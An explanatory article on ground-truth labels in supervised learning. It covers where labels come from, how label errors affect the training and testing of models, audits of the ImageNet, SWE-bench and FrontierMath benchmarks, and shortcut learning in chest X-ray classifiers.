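# Ground-Truth Labels in Supervised Learning, and Targets That Even Experts Cannot Observe

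## What a label is and where labels come from

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns to answer a question from past cases whose answers are already recorded. Engineers build most spam filters and many medical image readers this way. For example, a hospital that wants software to flag pneumonia, a lung infection, on chest X-rays might have its staff gather 10,000 old X-rays and mark each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The X-ray is the input, X, and the mark is the label, Y. A label is the value recorded for an example and then used as the right answer in training or testing. Whatever produces the label is called the labeller, which here is a person but can also be an instrument, a rule or another model.

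The engineers put 2,000 of the X-rays aside and fit a model to the other 8,000. The model is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers inside it; it takes in the pixels and gives out one of the two marks. Fitting means adjusting the numbers until f agrees with the labels as closely as possible. Written out, the procedure looks for the f that makes

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where n is the number of training examples and L, the loss, is a penalty for disagreement between the model's output and the label. A model could do well on this measure by memorising the 8,000 X-rays, so the engineers try it on the 2,000 that played no part in the fitting, the held-out test set. If it matches the label on 1,800 of them, its accuracy is 90%.

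Nothing in this procedure records whether any patient actually had pneumonia. That fact is the target, Y*, which is the quantity one wants the model to predict, whether or not anyone can observe it. The loss and the accuracy both compare the model with Y. People ordinarily treat Y and Y* as equal, usually without saying so. In satellite mapping, according to *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), analysts typically assume that their reference data are perfect. The assumption rarely holds, and the errors can make a map's apparent accuracy very different from its real accuracy.

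Suppose the model matches 1,800 of the 2,000 X-ray test labels, so the hospital measures its accuracy as 90%, but 100 of the labels are wrong. If the model agrees with all 100 wrong labels, it is right about only 1,700 patients, or 85%. If it disagrees with all 100, it is right about 1,900, or 95%.

Ground truth is the set of labels that a project treats as correct. The name makes it easy to forget that their correctness is an assumption.

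### From the ground to the dataset

The phrase "ground truth" has been used in remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites, since the 1960s. Some accounts date this use to 1972, based on a NASA report by Roger Hoffer, a forestry researcher at Purdue University. That date is too late, because Hoffer (1971) presented the report, *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, to a United Nations panel in Brazil at the end of 1971, and wrote in it that the term had lately "fallen into disfavor".

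Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, searched dictionaries and archives for earlier uses of "ground truth". The Oxford English Dictionary cites a poem from 1833, but there the term means a fundamental truth and is unrelated to measurement. The dictionary's first example of the remote-sensing sense is a talk from a 1964 symposium, printed in 1965. Woodhouse also found three papers from January and February 1964 in the CIA's online archive. One defines the term in a footnote as determining the actual state of the ground in support of airborne sensors. The earliest uses it without explanation, which suggests that its readers already knew it. Woodhouse could not find the first use, but thinks the term probably came from military reconnaissance, where one person flies over a target and another knows what is actually there.

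Supervised learning developed separately. Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, traces it to the pattern-recognition research of the 1950s and 1960s, whose test problem was reading printed letters. Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Paul Dinneen began in 1955 with two letters, A and O. They thought a machine could use labelled images to learn to tell the letters apart, without anyone giving it a definition of an A.

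The two lines had met by the time of Joyce (1978), *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach*, a NASA manual for mapping the land cover of Mississippi from Landsat satellite data. Field workers visited sites of about 16 hectares, each covering some thirty of the satellite's data cells, and wrote down what grew there. The computer used those sites as its examples and classified the rest of the state. Joyce put the verbs "train" and "recognize" in quotation marks, perhaps because this use of them was still new. The manual also defines the categories for the field workers. A "pine forest", for example, is one where pines make up at least 75% of the crown area in the upper canopy. Such written instructions are a labelling guideline, and people chose the 75% threshold in this one rather than observing it in the land.

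Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, could not send anyone to check the ground, as was still possible in Mississippi. They wanted a program to find small volcanoes in radar images from the Magellan probe, and the experts who labelled the images could give only what the paper calls a "subjective noisy estimate of the truth". Even for the Earth, the list of usual sources in Elmes (2020), *Accounting for training data error in machine learning applied to Earth observations*, starts with outlines that people trace on sharper images and includes field visits as one of the alternatives. Hoffer had already doubted that data from aerial photographs should be called ground truth, and he proposed "surface observations" instead. His proposal did not catch on. By Woodhouse's count, some 22,000 articles in computer science and engineering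 had used "ground truth" by 2021, against about 6,000 in remote sensing.

### Ways of making a label

In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff sort ground truths by source: direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowd consensus, and synthetic data. Labels can also come from later outcomes and automatic rules.

An instrument is often the safest labeller, but it can accurately measure the wrong thing. Woodhouse describes weather stations in Greenland that measure albedo, the share of sunlight a surface reflects, from 2.8 metres above the snow. Researchers used the readings to check satellite figures, and when the two disagreed, analysts often blamed the satellite. But a station measures a circle at most 21 metres across, while one satellite pixel is 463 metres wide. Ryan and colleagues flew a drone over the ice to compare the two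 and found that the stations overestimated the albedo of the wider area by up to 10%.

Some labels can be collected simply by waiting. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days can wait thirty days and look up who did. These labels are about as reliable as labels get, provided that the hospital cares about the returns themselves. If it cares about who fell ill again, the return is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for a target nobody recorded.

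Experts usually label medical images by eye. Högberg and colleagues describe a project in which experienced neurologists spent hours painting areas on slices of brain scans, and the engineers then treated the painted slices as the true values. A radiologist who marks chest X-rays does the same kind of labelling. The radiologist sees the same image that the model gets, so the label may contain expertise but need not contain any further information about the patient.

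Crowd workers are cheaper when the task needs no special training. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped to label ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train a generation of vision models. They checked whether each picture showed a given thing, and a picture went into the collection if enough of them agreed that it did. Mendon-Plasek describes a less tangible case, that of Perspective, a Google tool that scores online comments. Crowd workers rated more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages on a scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". A toxic comment was one rude or unreasonable enough to make you want to leave the discussion. This wording was deliberately vague because the project's manager did not want "some central definition" of what is good and bad.

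The developers then trained a classifier on those ratings and used it, instead of the crowd, to label all 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015. Much simpler programs can also produce labels. One could search the written report that came with each X-ray for the word "pneumonia" and mark the image accordingly, but it would mislabel the image if the radiologist had written "pneumonia ruled out". Programmers use a stricter kind of labeller, an automatic checker, which runs a piece of code against a set of tests and records pass or fail. The result is exact for what the tests cover, but the checker misses any bug they don't cover.

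Finally, researchers can create examples whose labels they already know. Högberg and colleagues cite researchers who inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to compare how well humans and a neural network would find them. The researchers knew which nodules were there because they had inserted them. Simulation supplies the ground truth here, although one of the dictionary definitions that Woodhouse quotes contrasts the two. The certainty covers only what the researchers built in, and whether real tumours look like the artificial ones remains an open question. Some medical projects lack even that certainty. They pool generated images with real ones, and experts then have to work out what the generated images show, so the labels again depend on uncertain expert judgement.

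### Choices that could have gone otherwise

The full title of *Position* calls every ground truth a human construction and "not an Objective Truth". Högberg and colleagues define a ground truth by the activity that produces it, namely deciding what the problem is, which values go in and which should come out. They identify four decisions in this process: where, when and whom to observe; which features to record; who defines the categories; and who does the labelling. Changing any of these decisions gives a different ground truth for the same task.

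Their examples include MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits that began as images of 128 by 128 pixels. In the 1990s its makers shrank them to 28 by 28 because computers were weak, and anyone using one of the thousands of classifiers trained on MNIST must still shrink a modern scan to that size. Undocumented processing made some public MRI data artificially easy, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans. A catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if the dataset held one image from before it formed and one from after. Other examples include the number of terrain classes on a map of Mars and a dataset that labels mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous".

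They recommend that dataset makers record their choices and the conditions under which the labels hold, and that researchers build several ground truths for one problem and compare the results on each. They also recommend speaking of "situated reliability", meaning that a model is reliable in a particular context and not in general.

Högberg and colleagues dispute the claim that these datasets are simply the best available representation of natural facts, because other choices would have led to other datasets. They also dispute the view of an expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor who records neutrally, because medical experts disagree with one another and, on a second look, with themselves. Crowds vary too. They think that more data, or more kinds of data, may make a model work in more places, but that no amount removes the element of choice. They respond to the complaint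 that all this documentation is too much work by saying that the work is necessary.

### Does "constructed" mean "not objective"?

Most of this seems right, and the recommendations are worth following whatever one thinks of the philosophy. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, which the authors reach in the body by calling the process of making a ground truth "contingent, and therefore subjective". The inference from contingent to subjective needs checking.

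Woodhouse wants to retire the phrase "ground truth" but makes an exception for cases like "this field is wheat", because the statement is either true or false and a person standing in the field is best placed to check. After someone has chosen the list of crops, the field and the day of the visit, the correct label depends only on what is growing there.

Canopy height is a harder case, and it supports Högberg and colleagues' argument better than most of their own examples. Surveyors on the ground calculate the height of a forest canopy by measuring individual trees and combining the results. Woodhouse lists seven ways to do this, from the plain average to the average of the hundred tallest trees per hectare, and for a single stand the answers can differ by several metres. One forest therefore has seven ground truths, and nothing in the forest determines which of them is *the* height. But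 once surveyors choose a definition, the stand has a correct value under it, and a surveyor who misreads the instrument gets that value wrong.

Högberg and colleagues write that some "genuinely fresh" Martian craters were probably labeled "not fresh" because the images did not go back far enough. Those labels can only be wrong if there is a fact about when the rock hit. In the terms used here, they are saying that Y differs from Y*, which is a serious objection to Y but not to Y*. Similarly, when radiologists disagree, at least some of them are wrong about the lung, but their disagreement does not change the lung itself. Nor does shrinking an image of a 7 to 28 pixels across change which digit it is.

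The argument shows that every *dataset* is the product of choices, but not that there is never anything for a label to be right or wrong about. For some targets, that stronger claim does seem true. The same comment might drive you out of a discussion but not me, and nothing in the comment determines whose answer counts. Yee (2025), in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation*, holds that people judge misinformation relative to what their own community prefers, and that the standards shift over time. Part of that judgement is whether a claim is false, which is an ordinary factual matter, but how misleading a true claim must be to count as misinformation is not.

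A project can also define its target as whatever its labellers record, so that Y equals Y* by definition and no label can be wrong. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, treats ground-truth datasets as reference points that define what a model has to learn and make its performance measurable. With the target defined by the labellers' records, however, accuracy measures how well the model imitates the labellers, not how well it finds pneumonia, which is presumably why the hospital bought the software.

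Measurement theory has a more useful test than whether a label is "constructed". The test, in the ISO standard that Woodhouse quotes, is whether one can conceive of a true value for the property, even if nobody can know it exactly. If so, the label is what the standard calls an "accepted reference value", and the question becomes how close it is to the true value. That depends on how anyone could find out the true value, which depends a good deal on how the target is worded. Anyone with the training can see whether an X-ray shows a shadow on the lung. Finding out whether the lung is infected may take a laboratory test, and if no available test settles it, a doctor can only infer the answer. A target is unobservable if no available labeller can read its value directly and people can at best infer it.

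| How one can know the target | Example | Where a label can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, from the model's own input | Whether a chest X-ray shows a pacemaker | Anyone who looks at the picture |
| By a means other than the model's input | Whether a field in a satellite image grows wheat | A visit to the field |
| Only later | Whether a patient returns to hospital within thirty days | Hospital records, thirty days on |
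| Only in a situation that did not occur | Whether a patient who took antibiotics would have recovered without them | No observation of this patient; at best an estimate from others |
| Only by inference | How much pain a patient who cannot speak is feeling | An observer's judgement from face, posture and pulse |
| Not settled by any fact | At what point a rude comment becomes "toxic" | A vote, or a rule that somebody lays down |

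## What a model learns from labels that contain errors

Any hospital's labels will be wrong about some patients. A model trained on them might average out the mistakes or learn to repeat them. Which happens depends on the kind of mistake, and can mostly be worked out from the loss function.

### What minimising the loss produces

Most classifiers output a probability instead of a yes or no, and engineers usually train them with the log loss. This loss penalizes the model more when it gave the recorded label a lower probability. A model that puts 90% on "pneumonia" gets a small penalty if the label is "pneumonia" and a large one if it is "no pneumonia".

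Imagine a large group of X-rays that look alike to the model, of which the staff marked 70% "pneumonia". The model has to give the whole group a single probability, s. If η (eta) is the share of the group marked "pneumonia", the average loss is

−[η · log s + (1 − η) · log(1 − s)]

This loss is smallest when s equals η, so training moves the model's output towards 0.7. Now suppose that 90% of these patients really had pneumonia and the staff missed some cases. A model that gave the true figure, 0.9, would have an average loss of 0.76 (with natural logarithms), while one that gave 0.7 would have a loss of 0.61, so training would favour the model that is wrong about the patients.

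η is P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the input. The hospital wants P(Y\*|X), the probability of the target given the input, which does not appear in the loss. Squared error, another common loss, is also minimized at P(Y|X).

This result applies to a model with plenty of data and enough flexibility to fit it. Real X-rays are never exactly alike, so the model has to pool similar ones. A very large model that trains for long enough can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them.

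### Random, one-sided and systematic errors

Let p be the probability that a patient has pneumonia given the X-ray, and suppose that the labellers slip at random, recording the wrong answer for a fraction r of patients, sick and healthy alike. The label is then "pneumonia" for 1 − r of the sick patients and for r of the healthy ones, so its probability is

(1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r

When each label has probability r = 0.2 of being wrong, the model learns to output 0.74 for a patient whose true probability p is 0.9. The model is underconfident, but it still outputs 0.5 when p is 0.5, and as long as r is below 0.5, a higher p gives a higher output. A hospital that treats everyone above 0.5 as a "yes" therefore makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels. If the hospital knows r, it can recover p by subtracting r from the output and dividing by 1 − 2r. At r = 0.5 the labels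 carry no information about the truth, and above that a higher p gives a lower output.

These label errors are random, meaning that nobody could predict from the X-ray which labels would be wrong. Random errors do more harm when they are all in one direction. Suppose the staff miss 40% of pneumonias at random but never record one in a healthy patient. If a patient has probability p of pneumonia, the probability of a "pneumonia" label is now 0.6p, which exceeds one half only when p exceeds 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The model will therefore predict "no pneumonia" for a patient who has an 80% chance of having it.

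| True probability of pneumonia | Model's output and decision, 20% of all labels flipped | Model's output and decision, 40% of pneumonias missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.32, no | 0.12, no |
| 0.60 | 0.56, yes | 0.36, no |
| 0.80 | 0.68, yes | 0.48, no |
| 0.90 | 0.74, yes | 0.54, yes |

This damage is repairable because the model still ranks the patients correctly. A hospital that knows the miss rate can lower its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 to recover the original decisions. If it only wants to know which hundred patients to examine first, it can use the ranking unchanged. Unlike misses, false alarms lower the value of p above which the model predicts pneumonia. If the staff catch every case but also record pneumonia in 20% of healthy patients, that value falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

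A systematic label error recurs on a recognisable kind of example, so the model learns it. Part of the lung lies behind the heart on a frontal X-ray. Suppose the staff miss every pneumonia there, even though it leaves a faint sign on the image. For X-rays with that sign, the probability of a "pneumonia" label is zero however ill the patients are, and a well-trained model will output something close to zero. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since these patients get the same output as healthy ones. More data from the same staff only pushes the output closer to zero. The held-out test set doesn't reveal the error either, because the same staff labelled it and the model's output matches their labels.

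Whether an error is random or systematic depends partly on the information in the model's input. Suppose a radiologist makes more mistakes at the end of a night shift. If nothing in the image indicates the time, those errors are random for the model. If the scanner prints the time in a corner of the image, the model can learn that labels follow a different pattern at five in the morning. Model size can also matter, because a larger model can detect subtler patterns and may learn an error that a smaller one would average out.

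### When a model can be more accurate than its labellers

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose that the X-ray fully determines whether a patient is sick, so that p is always 0 or 1, and that random errors flip 20% of the labels in each class. The model's output approaches 0.8 for sick patients and 0.2 for healthy ones, so with a threshold of 0.5 it classifies every patient correctly.

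With some labels flipped, the model needs more examples to reach the same result. The flips shrink the difference in average label between sick and healthy patients from 1 to 0.6, and the number of examples needed to detect a small difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. A group of X-rays that is only slightly more likely than not to show pneumonia would therefore take nearly three times as many labels to classify reliably.

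For a yes/no target, a model with enough data will give the right answer on a given kind of input if more than half of the labels for that kind are right. The labellers' overall accuracy doesn't determine this. Suppose 5% of X-rays show pneumonia behind the heart, and the staff miss all of these and mislabel a random 5% of the rest. Their labels are about 90% accurate overall. The model can average away the random errors and reach 95%, which is better than the staff, but it will still miss every case of pneumonia behind the heart. Researchers who train a strong model on a weaker model's labels hope for the same improvement, but they are also limited by errors the labeller makes consistently.

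The input also limits how accurate a model can be. If a laboratory test finds pneumonia in 70% of the patients whose X-rays look a certain way, no person or model working from the X-ray alone can be right about more than 70% of them, even with perfect labels. A model trained on laboratory results can read the images more accurately than a radiologist, but not more accurately than the laboratory test itself detects pneumonia.

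### Wrong labels in the test set

Random errors that do little harm in training can still distort the test. Let a be the model's true accuracy and q the share of test labels that are right. If the model's errors are independent of the labellers', the two agree when both are right or, for a yes/no question, when both are wrong. The measured accuracy is then

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

A model that is right 95% of the time, tested on labels that are right 90% of the time, scores 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A perfect model scores 0.90, because the test counts its right answer as a mistake wherever the label is wrong. A model that has learned to copy all the labellers' mistakes gets the highest score, 1.00, although it is right only 90% of the time and is the least accurate of the three.

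Under independence, models keep their ranking, because measured accuracy rises with a whenever q is above one half. The differences between models shrink, here to 80% of their real size. Anyone who knows q can calculate a from the measured accuracy, and statisticians can sometimes estimate q from how often several labellers agree. Independence would narrow the possible range for the hospital's test set, which has 100 wrong labels out of 2,000, to a single figure, so a measured accuracy of 90% would mean a true accuracy of about 94%.

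The formula also implies that a model whose errors are independent of the labellers' cannot be expected to score above q, so a higher score is a warning sign. If 10% of the labels are wrong and a model scores 97%, it has reproduced some of the wrong ones.

When a question has many possible answers, a model's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, so the second term is near zero and the score is close to aq.

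### Ten test sets in 2021

For a long time researchers studied errors in training labels and mostly assumed test labels were correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the test labels of ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. Having people re-examine every example would have cost too much, so they used models to choose which ones to examine. The prediction for each example came from a model that had not trained on it. From the predictions and the recorded labels, they estimated how often labellers mistake one category for another, such as a tiger for a cheetah, and so roughly how many labels were wrong. They then flagged that many examples, starting with those where the model's probability for the recorded label was furthest below its probability for another label.

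Five crowd workers looked at each flagged example and chose between the recorded label, the model's predicted label, both and neither. For the two largest datasets, they reviewed only a random sample of the flagged examples. A recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, so the flags alone would have been an unreliable measure of label errors. The error rates range from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles, and average at least 3.3%.

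The workers confirmed label errors in 2,916, or about 6%, of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers commonly use as its test set. For 1,428 of these photographs, a majority preferred the model's suggested label. For another 597, they said both labels fit the picture, and for the rest they chose neither label or could not agree.

This is a minimum, because the workers saw only flagged images. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a further sample, spending 67 seconds on each image instead of the workers' five, and the experts found problems in 16% of the images that the models had not flagged. That would put the total for ImageNet near 20%. But more than half of the problems among the unflagged images were pictures showing two of ImageNet's categories. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard on it is labelled only "desk" because each picture gets a single label, which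 is a different kind of problem from labelling a tiger "cheetah".

Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but changed it greatly on the 1,428 images with a clearly better label. On those images, NASNet-large ranked first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce systematic errors that the smaller ones had not. Northcutt and colleagues suggest two explanations but did not distinguish between them. Small models may be less able to fit such patterns, and developers may have chosen the designs of the newer, larger models by their scores on the faulty labels.

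The selection of images probably explains part of the reversal. The flags and suggested labels for ImageNet came from ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. An image could enter the group of 1,428 only if ResNet-50's predictions pointed to a different label from the recorded one and the workers agreed with ResNet-50. This favours models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to 2nd. If NASNet classified an image correctly but ResNet-50 made the same mistake as the labellers, the image was unlikely to be included.

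The paper's advice to consider smaller models when labels are poor is based on the same images. ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on corrected labels once the originally mislabelled images make up about 9% of the test set, up from 2.9%. Northcutt and colleagues raised the proportion by removing correctly labelled images, not by finding a dataset with more errors. So the finding that large models can learn labelling mistakes seems sound and fits the derivation above, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

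### Tests that reject working code

Many recent benchmarks, which are shared test sets for comparing models, use an automatic checker as the labeller. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a report of a fault or a missing feature with tests that the project's programmers wrote for their solution. A model gets the report and the old code but not the tests. The target is whether the model's change fixes the reported fault or adds the requested feature, and the label is whether the changed code passes all the tests.

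OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and discarding the faulty ones. Scores for its models and others later stalled near 80%, and the company investigated why. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

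In 49 of these, the tests required an implementation detail that the report never mentioned. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. Another 26 had tests for extra functions that the report left out. In one of them, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the model is told about only one but has to pass the tests for all three.

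The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that o3 kept failing, where unfair tests would be expected. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%, and a flawless programmer with no inside information would score around 84%. The audit would also have missed tests lax enough to accept bad code, because o3 would have passed them and those problems would not have been audited.

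Some models did have information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The auditors then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three reproduced original solutions or details of the problem text for some of the tasks. Their training data probably included this public code.

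Like the copying model in the arithmetic above, these models agree with the checker in cases where it is wrong. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It did not publish corrected scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

On the 731 public tasks of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Investigator agents, AI systems that could run the code and inspect the project, then examined each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision. Separately,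 five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

This time the auditors found lax tests as well as strict ones. The engineers judged inadequate tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents judged them to be the main fault in 4.1%. Errors in both directions make a score harder to interpret, because the tests may accept bad code from some models and reject good code from others.

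The pass rate of 80.3% is suspicious. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, only 66% to 73% are sound. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed broken tasks amounting to between 8% and 14% of the benchmark. Lax tests or lucky guesses about unstated requirements could explain much of that. Memorization could explain some of it, although OpenAI had found less leakage here than in SWE-bench Verified. The company withdrew its recommendation and advised developers to examine results carefully, again without publishing corrected scores.

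### FrontierMath

Errors occur even in mathematics benchmarks, where each problem has a definite answer that a program can compare with the model's. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems, developed with more than 60 mathematicians. Expert mathematicians checked every problem, but a second round of reviews, on a random sample, found errors that needed correction in about 1 in 20.

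That estimate was far too low. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a second version in June. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Problems added after the 2024 sample may account for part of the difference, but the experts seem to have missed many errors. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and a reviewer who doesn't solve it independently can easily miss a mistake in someone else's solution.

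Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. The formula predicts this. FrontierMath's answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so a mistaken model will almost never give the same wrong answer as a mistaken answer key, and the score is about aq. If every error caused the grader to reject a right answer, q was 0.58, and a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. All the models lose roughly the same proportion of their scores, so their ranking stays similar.

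The gain for any one model is harder to determine. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy article that relies on secondary leaderboards, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the score after the correction at about 75%.

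Some of the rise in scores probably comes from differences between the runs, such as settings or chance, and not from the corrections. The old version of this tier had 48 private problems, so a score of 35% means 17 were solved. Epoch AI removed seven problems and corrected twelve. If GPT-5.5 had failed all nineteen before and then solved all twelve corrected ones, it would have solved 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. Even this best case is slightly below the reported scores.

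Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page records a smaller correction from January 2026. A faulty grader had rejected correct answers to one problem from five configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models. The tier has only 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. A second problem had an error in its wording, so Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it.

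It also found that one of its public sample problems was misstated. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the question as printed but presumably not for the question its author had meant to ask.

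## Whether labeller and model mean the same thing by the target

The meaning of that sample problem changed once, between what its author intended and what was printed. A medical label usually passes through more steps. A developer has a target in mind, a colleague writes the guideline, labellers interpret it, a database stores their answers, a model fits a rule to the stored values, and a doctor reads the model's output. Even if everyone works carefully, the doctor may get the answer to a different question from the one the developer started with.

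### From the developer's intention to the doctor's screen

A hospital might want software that finds collapsed lungs and moves those X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. A lung collapses when air leaks into the space between it and the chest wall, which doctors call a pneumothorax. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The developers could train their model on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the dataset's makers extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports and did not verify them image by image.

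The hospital is imaginary but the collection is real, and the word "pneumothorax" could change its meaning like this on the way:

| Step | What "pneumothorax" means at this step |
|---|---|
| Developer's intention | A collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet |
| Guideline | Any pneumothorax that the report gives as present |
| Labeller's reading | A pneumothorax worth mentioning to a colleague who knows the patient |
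| Recorded value | 1 if a text program found the condition in the report, otherwise 0 |
| Rule the model fits | Air around the lung, or a chest drain, or some mixture of the two |
| Doctor's reading of the output | This patient needs help now |

The most damaging change in the target's meaning comes early. A patient who already has a chest drain may still have a pneumothorax, so the label is correct, but the patient doesn't need to be moved up the queue.

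The labeller's interpretation of the target is harder to check because nobody writes it down. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a collection of bone and joint X-rays with only two labels, "normal" and "abnormal". A radiologist had later reviewed the images and noted what each one showed. The label was "abnormal" for 92% of the fractures but only 60% of the worn joints. A worn joint isn't normal in the textbook sense, but it is rarely noteworthy, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that make no difference to the patient.

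Users can also change what a label means. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, watched a hospital try out a tool that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal" so that radiologists can read the urgent ones first. The managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", even though the condition is not normal, so in this hospital's queue "normal" effectively meant "can wait".

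### Two concepts, one set of labels

Every label in a training set can be correct without settling which concept the labels stand for. Write C(x) for "this X-ray shows a collapsed lung" and D(x) for "this X-ray shows a chest drain". If every training image shows both or neither, then

C(xᵢ) = D(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i

Both rules match all the labels and have the same loss, so the labels give no reason to prefer one. But the rules give different predictions for a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where the evidence fits more than one hypothesis and those hypotheses predict different things about new cases.

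Labels alone do not determine how a model will classify new images. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer yes or no for 2,000 held-out X-rays, and for each, some function gives those answers and also matches the labels of all 8,000 training images. A model's design and training procedure favour some rules over others, often rules that use whatever is easiest to detect. A drain, with its sharp edges, can be easier to detect than a small pneumothorax, which may be only a faint line.

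A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the target in the training data and that the model uses instead of the target, such as the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Labelled images that show only one of the two help, such as X-rays of untreated collapses, or of drains in patients whose lungs have already re-expanded. As with systematic label errors, more X-rays from the same source will not help, and neither will a test set held out from them.

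Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this shortcut by having a radiologist look through the mistakes of an existing model trained on ChestX-ray14. Many of the cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) that the model had missed were in patients without drains. The radiologist then marked which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, and 80% did.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, in line with published results, but 0.94 for collapses with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the model flagged a collapse, it was right 90% of the time in the drain group and 60% in the other. Untreated collapses are the life-threatening ones, so the model did worse on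 the patients who most needed it, and the overall AUC did not show this. The researchers call the problem hidden stratification, because the single label "pneumothorax" does not distinguish between groups on which the model performs very differently.

These numbers alone don't prove that the model was using the drains. Doctors often leave small collapses undrained, so the images without drains may be harder for anyone to read. Even a model that ignored drains would show part of the gap between 90% and 60%, because only a fifth of the collapses had no drain, and alarms are less often right when a condition is rarer.

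*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. Its models gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to X-rays with drains even among the images labelled as having no pneumothorax, where the size of the collapse can't be the explanation. The shortcut also seems to explain why earlier research found that such models perform differently on men and women. In CheXpert, another public collection, 23.0% of the men without pneumothorax had drains, against 14.7% of the women. Once Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common in both sexes in the test set, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

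They then found a probable second shortcut, this one for atelectasis, a condition in which part of the lung loses its air. They looked at 200 images without the condition, 100 from the group the model handled worst and 100 from the group it handled best. Heart-monitor cables appeared in 95% of the first 100 images and 10% of the second.

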